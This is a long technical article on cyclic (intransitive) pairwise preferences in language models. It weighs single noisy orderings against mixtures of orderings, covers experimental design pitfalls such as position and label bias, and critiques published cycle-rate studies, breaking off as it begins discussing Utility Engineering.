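# Intransitive choices in language models: noise around one ordering, or several orderings combined

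## What a cycle in a model's choices is, and what could cause it

Choices are intransitive, or form a cycle, when a chooser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Economists, psychologists and voting theorists have long studied such cycles in people and groups, largely because most theories of rational choice rule them out. Language models' choices can form cycles too, and often do when researchers give a model many pairs of jokes and ask which joke in each pair is funnier. One explanation is that the model has a single ranking of the jokes and sometimes departs from it by chance. Another is that the answers come from several rankings, each without cycles, and cycles appear only when the answers are combined. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue for several rankings in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, based on repeated choices by seven open-weight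 models. Most of the tools for testing these explanations come from an older dispute about human choice.

### Choices, orderings and cycles

A pairwise choice is an answer to a question that asks for one of two items and does not allow a tie, such as which of two cities has more people or which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit. A language model computes a probability for each possible answer and then samples one, so it can answer the same question differently on different occasions. The choice probability p(i,j) is the fraction of times the model picks item i over item j when asked the same question many times. If we ignore outputs that name neither item, p(j,i) = 1 − p(i,j).

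An ordering ranks all the items from most to least preferred. Orderings are transitive, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. No ordering can match every choice in a cycle. If a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, an ordering that matched all three choices would have to rank A above itself.

A one-shot cycle is a cycle among three single answers, one for each pair of options. It can arise by chance because each answer is a random draw. A majority cycle is a cycle among choice probabilities, in which the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time. This is a stable feature of how the model responds to those three questions.

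### One ordering with random error

The usual way to make the single-ranking explanation precise is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item i one score, s(i), and sets

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))).

The probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the gap between their scores. With equal scores it is 1/2. With a gap of 1, the higher-scored item is chosen with probability 0.73, and this probability approaches 1 as the gap widens. The process can also be pictured as the model adding a new random error to each score every time it answers, then picking the item with the higher total. Other single-ordering models use a different error distribution but still give each item one score.

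A majority cycle is impossible under Bradley–Terry, because p(i,j) exceeds 1/2 exactly when i has the higher score. But one-shot cycles, where each question is asked once, are quite common. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Then A beats B with probability 0.73, B beats C with probability 0.73, and A beats C with probability 0.88. The chance of A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6 per cent, and the opposite cycle is just as likely. So a model with a single, unchanging ordering still produces a cycle in about one of every eight sets of three answers. If the three scores are equal, the figure rises to one in four.

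Variation of this sort is sampling noise, and repeating the questions reduces its effect. With 25 answers to each of the three questions above, the chance that the majorities form a cycle drops below one in 10,000. Repetition helps less when the scores are nearly tied. If the three scores are exactly equal, each majority is a coin flip however many answers one collects, and the observed majorities form a cycle about a quarter of the time. The three proportions do, however, get closer to one half as answers accumulate. To tell a real cycle from noise, one therefore has to check how far above one half the proportions are and whether they stay there as more answers are collected, not just which side they fall on.

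### A cycle made of consistent parts

Now suppose the model has three orderings, ABC, BCA and CAB, each listed from best to worst. Each time it answers, it picks one of the three at random, with equal probability, and follows it without error.

| Ordering in use | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | B | A |
| BCA | B | B | C |
| CAB | A | C | C |
| Share of answers | A: 2/3 | B: 2/3 | C: 2/3 |

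So p(A,B) = p(B,C) = p(C,A) = 2/3. This is a fairly strong majority cycle, even though every answer came from an ordering with no cycle. Collecting more answers will make the estimates of these three probabilities more precise, but it will not remove the cycle.

The example comes from the theory of voting, where the three orderings belong to three equal blocs of voters; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives it in that form. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) apply it to one person. A professor meets her student three times a week and always chooses whichever of two meeting places is nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings, and the order of the three possible places by distance is different from each. Over many meetings she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, two times in three. She applies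 the same transitive rule every time, but the student concludes that the professor's preferences are irrational. Regenwetter and colleagues use the case to separate variability, where a chooser does not want the same thing every time, from inconsistency, where a chooser's wants on a single occasion form no ordering, because the two can easily look alike in choice data.

A mix of orderings need not produce a majority cycle. If one ordering has 80 per cent of the weight and the model follows it without error, that ordering decides every majority, so there is no cycle. The absence of majority cycles is therefore poor evidence for a single ordering. Two orderings can be enough to produce a cycle, but only if the model follows at least one of them loosely. If it follows both without error, the heavier one decides every majority, and equal weights give ties wherever the two disagree. But if the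 model uses the ordering ABC for 40 per cent of its answers and follows it strictly, and uses the reverse ordering, CBA, for the other 60 per cent but follows it loosely, with score gaps of 1 between neighbours, then p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.56 and p(C,A) is 0.53, which is a majority cycle. In the model that Chawla and colleagues fit, each component (one of the orderings, with its scores and its weight) is loose in this way, so a few components can account for many cycles.

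### Other causes that survive repetition

Some cycles are artefacts of how the researcher asks the question. A model that has no preference among the items and always names the one it sees first will produce a cycle when asked "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?". Repeating these prompts doesn't remove the cycle, but showing each pair in both orders equally often does, because the model then chooses each item in a pair half the time. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which counts cycles in the verdicts of Llama 3 models acting as judges, varies the order of the options for this reason. The labels on the options can bias choices in the same way. The effects of wording are harder to classify, because if two phrasings of the question bring out different orderings, pooling the answers gives a genuine mix of orderings, but one that the researcher created.

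A cycle can also come from a fixed quirk in how a model compares a particular pair. A model may reliably make the same mistake when comparing two particular cities, yet compare both of them correctly with every other city. The error has to be specific to the pair, because a model that believes Denver is enormous will move Denver up its ordering without creating a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) offers a statistical description that suits such cases. It gives each item a merit, as standard models do, and adds a separate cyclic part built from as few elementary cycles as the data allow. This description shows where the cycles are, but not whether a quirk, a bias or a strange rule of choice caused them.

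The last possible cause is a choice rule that is itself intransitive. For example, a chooser might compare one pair on one feature and the next pair on a different feature. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses this principle to build a dataset from sets of responses to the same prompt, with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The deciding quality changes from pair to pair, so A can beat B on honesty, B can beat C on helpfulness, and C can beat A on honesty. A model that followed such a rule would make each of these three choices with probability 1. The cycles were built into the dataset, so they show that such a rule is possible, but not whether any model follows one.

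This last possibility is easy to confuse with the mix of orderings, because an intransitive rule can also be built from orderings. If the model takes a vote among ABC, BCA and CAB before every answer, instead of drawing one of them, A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, each by two votes to one. Each of these choices then has probability 1, compared with 2/3 when the model draws one ordering. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) studies a voting model and shows that a three-dimensional version can produce cycles of any strength and length. Drawing one ordering per answer is far more restrictive, because the probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality, which can be tested. Chawla and colleagues describe a "parliament of thoughts" whose weighted aggregate produces each answer, which sounds like a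 vote, but the model they fit draws one component for each answer. Throughout, "multi-ordering model" means only a model that draws one ordering for each answer.

Collecting more answers removes sampling noise but does not help tell the remaining causes apart. Swapping positions, labels and wordings exposes many of the artefacts. A majority cycle that survives these checks could still come from several orderings, from quirks of the pairs or from an intransitive rule. Telling these apart requires looking at the sizes of the choice probabilities and how they relate to each other across many items.

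### From church elections to the single chooser

Chawla and colleagues give Ramon Llull, the thirteenth-century Majorcan philosopher, too much credit when they trace to him the idea that consistent preferences can add up to a cycle. Llull did design elections in which voters compare candidates two at a time. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001), in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, edit three texts on such elections, the earliest from before 1283 and the latest from 1299. In the earliest, the candidate who wins the most comparisons is elected, and a tie is settled by a second vote and then by lot. Such a scheme can produce cycles, but the example of a cycle that Hägele and Pukelsheim give is modern. McLean and London (1992), in *Ramon Lull and the Theory of Voting*, consider whether one passage shows that Llull found cycles five centuries early, and decide that this reading "puts too much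 strain on the text". They add that his 1299 procedure could not have revealed a cycle anyway, because it eliminates the loser of each comparison and skips that candidate's remaining comparisons.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet found that there may be no candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others. The word "cycle" for this situation came from C. L. Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) in 1876. *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) showed that any pattern of pairwise majorities can arise from voters who each have a transitive ordering. Several orderings could therefore always account for the directions of a model's majorities. Because the directions alone can never count against that explanation, it needs some other test.

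May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, extended the subject from groups to individuals. May argued that utility theory requires transitive preferences, but that people's observed preferences sometimes form cycles. May also argued that cycles should be expected when a person judges by many criteria at once, since the criteria can play the role of voters in an electorate.

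### What hangs on the answer

Most work on language models assumes a single ordering. Reward models, which score a model's candidate responses during training, usually rest on Bradley–Terry, which cannot represent a cyclic preference, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out. Rankings that use language models as judges commonly make the same assumption, and so do studies of what models value, such as *Utility Engineering*. One reason is that Bradley–Terry is easier to fit. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no parametric model able to express intransitive preferences has a concave log-likelihood, so fitting one can get stuck on a solution that is not the best available, a problem Bradley–Terry does not have.

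If the cycles are sampling noise, assuming a single ordering does no harm, and averaging over more answers will recover that ordering. But if the cycles come from several orderings, averaging can produce a ranking that matches none of them. In the three-ordering example, which is the extreme case, each item wins exactly half of its comparisons overall, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Someone reading those scores would report that the model is indifferent, even though each sampled answer a user sees comes from an ordering with a definite favourite.

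## Collecting the choices and counting the cycles

To tell the explanations apart, a researcher needs good estimates of the choice probabilities and a way of asking that does not itself create cycles. The protocol that Chawla and colleagues used meets most of these requirements, but it assigns labels to the options in a flawed way.

### Pairs and positions

Chawla and colleagues used four sets of 50 items (jokes, pedestrians in the path of a runaway car, US cities and radioactive isotopes) and asked about every pair within each set. Each set has 1,225 pairs (n(n − 1)/2 for n items) and 19,600 triples. A triple can be checked for a cycle only if the model has answered all three of its questions, so skipping pairs rules out many triples. A researcher who asks about a random 40 per cent of the pairs gets all three answers for only 6.4 per cent of the triples (0.4³).

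The choice of items also affects the number of cycles. Items that lie close together are hard to separate, so they produce cycles whether the model has one ordering or several. Chawla and colleagues went down a list of cities ordered by population and skipped any city within 3,000 residents of the one before, because some neighbours on the list differ by less than the error in the census estimates.

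The next decision is which item to put first in each question, since this can determine whether the answers form a cycle. The model from the earlier example, which always picks the first item, produces a cycle if the questions present (A,B), (B,C) and (C,A). If the last question presents (A,C) instead, its answers fit the ordering ABC perfectly, even though the model is still only picking the first item.

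| How the researcher arranges each pair | What a model that always picks the first item appears to have |
|---|---|
| The item higher on the researcher's list comes first | A perfect ordering, identical to the list |
| Random order, one question per pair | Cycles in about a quarter of all triples |
| Both orders, equally often | No preference: every choice probability is 1/2 |

Only the last design gives the right answer, and it also works for milder position bias. Suppose a model has one ordering and adds a bonus to the score of whichever item comes first. The bonus can reverse close pairs and create cycles in any single arrangement. But if the researcher averages an item's probability of being chosen over both orders, the result exceeds 1/2 exactly when that item has the higher score, even if the size of the bonus differs from pair to pair. The averaged probability is a less reliable measure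 of the strength of preference, since a large bonus moves it towards 1/2.

The order in which two statements are shown matters most when the model only weakly prefers one of them. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tests a judging model called JEV on 27,367 pairs of statements, each in both orders. When JEV gave its choice a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, swapping the statements changed the winner in 11 per cent of pairs. When the probability was above 0.95, swapping changed the winner in none of the 12,103 pairs.

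The order in which options are presented can also determine which triples look intransitive. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Llama 4 compared violations of seven moral principles, grouped by severity, with each pair shown in both orders. Among the four most severe groups, two have the same intransitive triple in both orders. A third has a different intransitive triple in each order, and the fourth has one only when the order is reversed. A researcher who had used only one order would have reported cycles that depend on that order.

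### Wordings, labels and fresh contexts

Chawla and colleagues wrote four versions of the instructions for each task. For the jokes, two versions tell the model that it is a professional comedian and two do not. In each pair, one version uses "Select the funnier one" and the other uses "Determine which joke is funnier". Four versions are enough to show whether wording matters, but they are a small sample of all the ways to ask. Repeating the questions gives a more precise average over these four wordings but does not show how the model would answer with a fifth. Storing the wording and the order with each answer makes it possible to test later for cycles within a single condition.

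Each option needs a label for the model to answer with, and models may favour some labels over others, such as "A" over "B". The usual remedy is to draw the labels at random. Chawla and colleagues drew two different letters for each pair of options, but according to their published algorithm, they drew them only once and used them in every question about that pair. For example, Denver might be "K" and Detroit "F" in every wording, order and repeat.

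This can create cycles even when a model has no view about the items. If the model always picked the letter nearer the start of the alphabet, the item with the earlier letter would win its pair every time. Because the letters for different pairs are drawn independently, about a quarter of all triples would form majority cycles, and collecting more answers would only make those cycles look more certain. Nothing suggests that real models have such an extreme habit. Still, Chawla and colleagues ran no separate check on labels, although their summary of results says that they controlled for label bias. Holding the wording and the order fixed does not help, because the letters stay the same. Drawing new letters for every question, or swapping the two letters in half of the questions, would solve the problem.

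Each question should also go into a fresh context, with no earlier questions or answers for the model to see. Otherwise the model may try to agree with what it has already said, and the answers stop being independent. (Putting several questions into one context is useful for another purpose, finding out whether a model keeps to one ordering through a conversation.)

### Repeats, refusals and cost

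Chawla and colleagues asked each question several times in each of the eight conditions (four wordings in two orders). They do not report how many times. With ten answers per condition, the total for one model and one task would be

1,225 pairs × 4 wordings × 2 orders × 10 answers = 98,000 queries.

The standard error of an estimated choice probability is √(p(1 − p)/m), where m is the number of answers. For a probability near 1/2, it is 0.16 with the ten answers from a single condition and 0.06 with all 80. The pooled answers can therefore usually distinguish a probability of 2/3 from 1/2, a gap of three standard errors, but cannot reliably distinguish 0.6 from 1/2. Separating 0.55 from 1/2 by two standard errors takes 400 answers per pair, or 490,000 queries for all 1,225 pairs. Even then, with so many pairs, many estimates will be off by two standard errors or more by chance.

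Models take far more computing time when they write out their reasoning before answering. Chawla and colleagues used about 251 hours of GPU time to produce the final set of answers across all seven models and four tasks. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, took 44 of these hours, while Qwen 2.5 14B, which is the same size but answers directly, took less than one.

Models often refuse to decide in difficult moral cases, or say that they are picking at random. Chawla and colleagues discarded every output that did not name one of the two labels, so a random pick counts as a choice and a refusal is dropped. This is harmless if refusals are equally common in both orders, but otherwise it can undo the balance between the orders. Suppose a model picks the first item whenever it answers. It answers all ten questions that list A first, but refuses five of the ten that list B first. Pooling the counts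 gives A ten wins out of 15, an apparent probability of 0.67. Calculating the proportion for each order and then averaging the two gives the correct 0.5. Chawla and colleagues made this correction in one of their checks, but their main analysis pools the counts.

Another option is to let the model declare a tie. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) allowed ties when it asked models which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients should go first. The models sometimes named one case and then argued for the other, so a second language model read each response and extracted the decision. This recovers some answers but can add the second model's mistakes to the first one's. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), allowing ties also increased both position bias and the number of cycles. It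 is therefore safer to force a choice and report the number of discarded outputs for each pair and order.

### Token probabilities and temperature

Researchers can sometimes avoid repeated sampling by reading the model's probabilities directly. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the model answers with the label alone, a researcher can get the probabilities of the two labels from one query, rather than estimating them by sampling, and rescale them to add up to 1. This reduces the example above from 98,000 queries to 9,800. Xu and colleagues used this method with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, but still made two calls for each order because the service did not return exactly the same probabilities every time.

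The shortcut needs access to the probabilities, which some providers withhold, and it fails for models that reason before answering. The reasoning has usually determined the choice before such a model reaches the label, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1. Because the reasoning varies from sample to sample, the choice probability is an average over many chains of reasoning, and only repeated sampling can estimate it.

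The temperature setting also changes what the answers mean. At temperature 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more probable token, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable one. For a one-token answer, temperature T divides the log odds by T, so a choice with a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1 has a probability of 0.98 at temperature 0.1.

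At temperature 0, a model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question, apart from small computational irregularities, so sampling noise cannot explain a cycle. If a single score for each item fixed the probabilities, as in Bradley–Terry, the model would always choose the higher-scoring item and no cycle could occur. For a model that answers directly, a cycle at temperature 0 therefore means the underlying probabilities contain a majority cycle, at least for that order and wording. The cycle can still be an artefact of position or labels. It also does not show how strong the preferences are, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same answer.

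Cycles found at temperature 0 need more caution when the model is a reasoning model. The model takes the most probable token at every step, so it follows a single chain of reasoning, which may end in a conclusion it rarely reaches when sampling. A cycle built from such conclusions is repeatable, but averaging over sampled chains could make it disappear.

Temperature 0 can also remove evidence about whether a model has one ordering or several. In the earlier example of three equally weighted orderings, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 2/3 each. At temperature 0, a model that answers directly with these probabilities would make each of the three choices every time. The data would then look as if each answer came from a majority vote among the orderings, rather than from one ordering drawn at a time. At temperature 0.1 the probabilities would be 0.999, which is hardly better.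 Chawla and colleagues sampled at each model's default temperature, which keeps more of the variation.

### Counting cyclic triples

Once every pair has a winner, there is a quick way to count the cycles without inspecting each triple. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others. In a cycle, no item does. An item with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so adding up these numbers over all items gives the number of triples without a cycle. The rest are cycles:

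T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(i)(w(i) − 1)/2,

where n is the number of items and w(i) is the number of wins of item i. Statisticians call these cycles circular triads.

Suppose five items have 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins. Of the ten triples, six have no cycle because the first item beats both others, and three have no cycle because the second item does. The remaining triple contains the three items with one win each, and it is a cycle because none of them beats both others.

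Kendall and Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistency in 1940:

ζ = 1 − T / T(max),

where T(max) is the largest possible number of cycles. It is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. Five items can form at most five cycles, so in the example the coefficient is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the choices fit an ordering perfectly.

A coefficient of 0 means that the choices contain as many cycles as possible, which is more than random answering produces on average. A judge who tosses a coin for every pair makes a quarter of all triples cyclic on average, which gives an average coefficient of 0.5 with five items, 0.25 with ten and 0.06 with 50. A coefficient of 0.5 therefore matches the chance average for five items but is far above it for 50. The share of cyclic triples is easier to compare across studies. In large sets, the coefficient is close to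 1 minus four times that share.

When each pair has many answers, there are two different things to count. One is majority cycles, using the item that won more than half of the answers as the winner, with a stated rule for exact ties. The other is the rate of one-shot cycles that the choice probabilities imply, which for each triple is

p(A,B) × p(B,C) × p(C,A) + p(B,A) × p(C,B) × p(A,C).

If the model has a single ordering with clear gaps, the majority count should fall as more answers are collected. The one-shot rate settles at a fixed value, which can be high even for a model with one ordering.

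### How many cycles one noisy ordering produces

With coin flips, two of the eight equally likely sets of answers to three questions are cycles, which gives the 25 per cent. Bradley–Terry choices produce fewer cycles, but the rate falls slowly at first as preferences get stronger. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6, then A beats C with probability 0.69. One of the two possible cycles has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31 and the other 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69, both about 11 per cent. The total is 22 per cent, only slightly below the coin-flip rate.

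| p(A,B) and p(B,C) | p(A,C) under Bradley–Terry | One-shot cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 22% |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 2% |

The three equally weighted orderings produce one-shot cycles 33 per cent of the time, not much more than one ordering with small gaps. Less balanced mixes produce fewer cycles. Almost any rate between 0 and 25 per cent therefore fits both explanations, unless the researcher also knows how decisive the individual choices are.

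The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. Under Bradley–Terry, the two directions are equally likely in any triple. In the three-ordering example, the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A is eight times as likely as the reverse. But an imbalance is evidence only against Bradley–Terry, because other single-ordering models, which use a different curve to convert score gaps to probabilities, can produce one too.

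### Published cycle rates

Xu and colleagues studied language models as judges of chatbots using AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares two chatbots' responses to the same instruction. For sets of three chatbots, they averaged the judge's token probabilities over both orders of each pair of responses, then counted the instructions on which the three verdicts formed a cycle. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed cycles on 4.0 per cent of instructions when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5 per cent when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate stayed between 21 and 23 per cent regardless of the differences in quality.

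The weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, produces cycles at close to the rate of coin flips, and its sensitivity to position may explain why. Swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96 per cent of instructions. Averaging over both orders then leaves many probabilities very near 1/2, where tiny differences decide the winner. These cycles look like indifference and are not good evidence of rival orderings. Consistent with this, averaging gave slightly more cycles than random placement for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but cut them by 17 to 44 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo.

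Sampling noise and position bias don't explain some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles, which occurred on instructions where swapping the order of the responses changed none of the three verdicts. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge has hidden criteria that work like rock-paper-scissors when responses are of similar quality. They did not test this explanation against the alternatives that the judge combines several orderings or has fixed quirks about particular pairs.

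They also found that pooling different questions can remove cycles. When they averaged the verdicts over all instructions, the win rates among 20 chatbots contained no cycle, though smaller discrepancies remained. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, its own responses had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus's. Bradley–Terry would then predict 0.68 for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 0.72.

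Rates of intransitivity vary widely among more recent judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had models compare long answers to the same question at temperature 0 and took the majority of three calls. The verdicts violated transitivity in 4.7 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause at that temperature. Position bias is more plausible, because they do not mention swapping the order of the answers in this test, and swapping lowered the accuracy of Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash by nearly two percentage points elsewhere in the study.

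The denominator of the cycle rate is also unclear. Jahan and colleagues describe a triple as "not testable" if B beats both A and C, since the choice between A and C cannot then create a cycle. But such a triple is transitive, and leaving it out inflates the rate. If every choice were a coin flip, a quarter of triples would be of this kind, and dropping them would raise the expected rate from 25 to 33 per cent.

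Pokharel and colleagues asked three small models about a random 40 per cent of pairs, at temperature 0.1 and in random order. Their coefficients of consistency correspond to cycles in about 2 to 5 per cent of triples. *JEV versus LLMs* reports the lowest rate, with 639 cycles among the 82,160 triples of 80 responses.

| Study and judge | How the judge answered | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Token probabilities, average of both orders | 4.0–8.5% |
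| Xu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Token probabilities, average of both orders | 20.9–22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues, three models | Temperature 0, majority of three calls | 4.7–15.3% |
| Pokharel and colleagues, three models | Temperature 0.1, random order, 40% of pairs | about 2–5% |
| *JEV versus LLMs*, JEV | All pairs of 80 responses | 0.8% |

These figures cannot be used to rank the judges, because the items differ in how close they are. Chawla and colleagues do not publish cycle rates. They count triples that fail a stricter condition, including some that do not form cycles. Their figures for DeepSeek-R1 14B on city populations are also inconsistent, with 5.7 per cent in the main text and 42 per cent in an appendix. Neither number is usable without the exact rule and denominator.

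It is not clear whether reasoning reduces cycles. Xu and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles. Pokharel and colleagues tested a version of Llama 8B trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and it was less consistent than the ordinary Llama 3 8B on all four of their datasets. In Chawla and colleagues' tests, however, DeepSeek-R1 14B, a Qwen model with the same kind of training, departed less from what one ordering would require than Qwen 2.5 14B did on three of four tasks. But the models compared in these last two studies differ in more than whether they reason. Testing a current model on the same pairs with its reasoning switched on and off would settle the question, but such a comparison appears to be missing.

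### Consistent answers and stable rankings

Even if one run of answers contains few cycles, the next may produce a different ranking. Pokharel and colleagues show this with two artificial judges. One picks a random ordering at the start of each run and uses it throughout, so no run contains a cycle, but the rankings from different runs are unrelated. The other gives the same answers in every run, so its ranking never changes, even though some of those answers form cycles. A model that draws a new ordering for every answer differs from both. It produces cycles within a run, but its rankings can still be stable if there are enough answers to average over.

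To measure stability, Pokharel and colleagues ran each model twice, built a ranking from each run, and compared the two with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They used records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people seeking housing, and of 500 emergency patients. The results on the family data were as follows.

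| Model | Coefficient of consistency | Kendall's τ between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 8B version) | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Qwen had the most cycles, with the lowest consistency on three of the four datasets, and the most stable ranking, with the highest stability on all four. On the emergency data, however, the three models' stability scores are too close to separate (0.895 to 0.897). In simulated Bradley–Terry data with a fixed number of items, consistency and stability rise and fall together. Qwen departs from this pattern, which could mean that the same cycles return in each run.

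Position bias could also produce this pattern. In the family data, each household appeared in about 280 comparisons per run, in random positions. Over that many comparisons, position effects largely cancel out in a household's overall rank, but they still create cycles among individual triples. The two runs also used different random selections of pairs, so the stability score mixes changes in the answers with changes in the questions. A researcher has to ask about the same pairs again, in both orders, and compare the answers pair by pair to learn whether a model's cycles recur.

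Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the number of items, n, grew, whereas in their Bradley–Terry simulations it fell in proportion to 1/n². They conclude that the language models' errors do not have the structure that Bradley–Terry describes, in which distant items are easier to compare than close ones.

The comparison does not support this. To vary the number of items, they took random subsets of one fixed set, from 10 per cent of the items upwards. Every triple is equally likely to end up in a random subset of a given size. If the full set of n items contains T cycles, a random subset of m items contains on average

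T × [m(m − 1)(m − 2)] / [n(n − 1)(n − 2)]

of them. Dividing by the number of triples in the subset gives the same share as in the full set. The five items with 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins show this on a small scale. One of their ten triples is a cycle. There are five ways to choose four of the items, and two of these contain the cycle, as one of four triples. The average share is 2/5 × 1/4, which is again one in ten. A constant rate is thus guaranteed for any set of answers, including answers that come from a Bradley–Terry model.

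The simulated rate fell for a different reason. The simulation added each new item to the end of the scale, at a fixed distance from its neighbour. With a gap of 0.3 between neighbours, the distance from best to worst is 5.7 for 20 items and 29.7 for 100. Most triples in the larger set contain items that are very far apart, and such triples almost never form cycles. New households mostly have levels of need between those of households already in the set. If simulated items were added in the same way, the Bradley–Terry rate would also stay about constant.

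The observed rate of cycles also doesn't count against Bradley–Terry. Pokharel and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry would predict almost no cycles with hundreds of items, but this assumes a particular gap between the scores of neighbouring items. A smaller gap produces more cycles. For any number of items, the gap can be set to give any average coefficient between the coin-flip level and 1, and all the coefficients they observed lie in that range. In their own simulations, they adjusted the gap this way to get the same coefficient with 20, 50 and 100 items. A valid test would keep the items fixed, estimate their scores from the language model's answers, and check whether those scores predict as many cycles as the answers contain.

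## Testing whether one noisy ordering is enough

A test of whether a single noisy ordering explains a model's choices has to specify the kind of noise. Chawla and colleagues assume that every item gets the same amount of noise, and under that assumption they reject a single ordering for nearly every model and task. But the best-known single-ordering account of language models, in *Utility Engineering*, lets the amount of noise differ between items, so their rejection does not apply to it.

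### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that a chooser who picks A over B and B over C, each with probability at least 1/2, also picks A over C with probability at least 1/2. If no pair is tied at 1/2, this holds exactly when the choice probabilities contain no majority cycle. A chooser with one ordering satisfies it as long as the higher-ranked item in each pair wins more than half the time, even if some pairs are much noisier than others. So if the underlying probabilities violate weak transitivity, the choices cannot come from a single ordering with noise that leaves the higher-ranked item ahead in every pair.

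Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter, requiring p(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C) whenever both are at least 1/2. It holds if the chooser adds independent noise with the same distribution to each item's score. The probability p(i,j) is then F(s(i) − s(j)), where F never falls as the gap between the scores grows. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which F is the logistic curve. A failure of strong transitivity therefore rules out Bradley–Terry and every other model with independent, identically distributed noise.

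Moderate stochastic transitivity, a condition of intermediate strength, requires p(A,C) to be at least as large as the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C). *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) treats all three conditions as alternative assumptions about one underlying ordering of the items.

An example from Singh and Davidov shows how much the weak and strong conditions differ. They take three evenly spaced items and add a cyclic part, which strengthens A against B and B against C, and weakens A against C by the same amount. Their comparisons produce real numbers, such as the margin of a win, but the example also works with log odds. With a gap of 1 between neighbours, the choice probabilities are as follows.

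| Size of the cyclic part | p(A,B) and p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Strong transitivity | Weak transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 | holds | holds |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | just holds | holds |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | fails | holds |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | fails | just holds |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.27 | fails | fails |

Across a wide range, from 0.5 to 2, the choices break strong transitivity and still contain no majority cycle.

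Estimated probabilities can fail either condition by chance, so a test has to allow for sampling noise. Iverson and Falmagne applied one such test, the likelihood-ratio test, to transitivity in 1985. The researcher finds the transitive probabilities that make the data most likely, then checks how much more likely the data become when the probabilities can take any values. Suppose a model answers three questions 90 times each, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in 60 of the 90. The best-fitting transitive probabilities leave two of the three at 2/3 and set the other to 1/2. Twice the resulting drop in log-likelihood is 10.2. If one pair were truly tied and the other two clear-cut, this number would exceed 2.7 only 5 per cent of the time, so chance is a poor explanation of the cycle.

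Ties, where a choice probability is exactly 1/2, make the theory harder. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) points out that a sequential test from 2021 has no guarantee when there are any ties, and develops a likelihood-ratio test with results for any number of items. There is also a practical difficulty with 50 items, which have far too many possible orderings to check one by one.

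### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have coherent preferences, which a single utility function describes well. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, at temperature 1.

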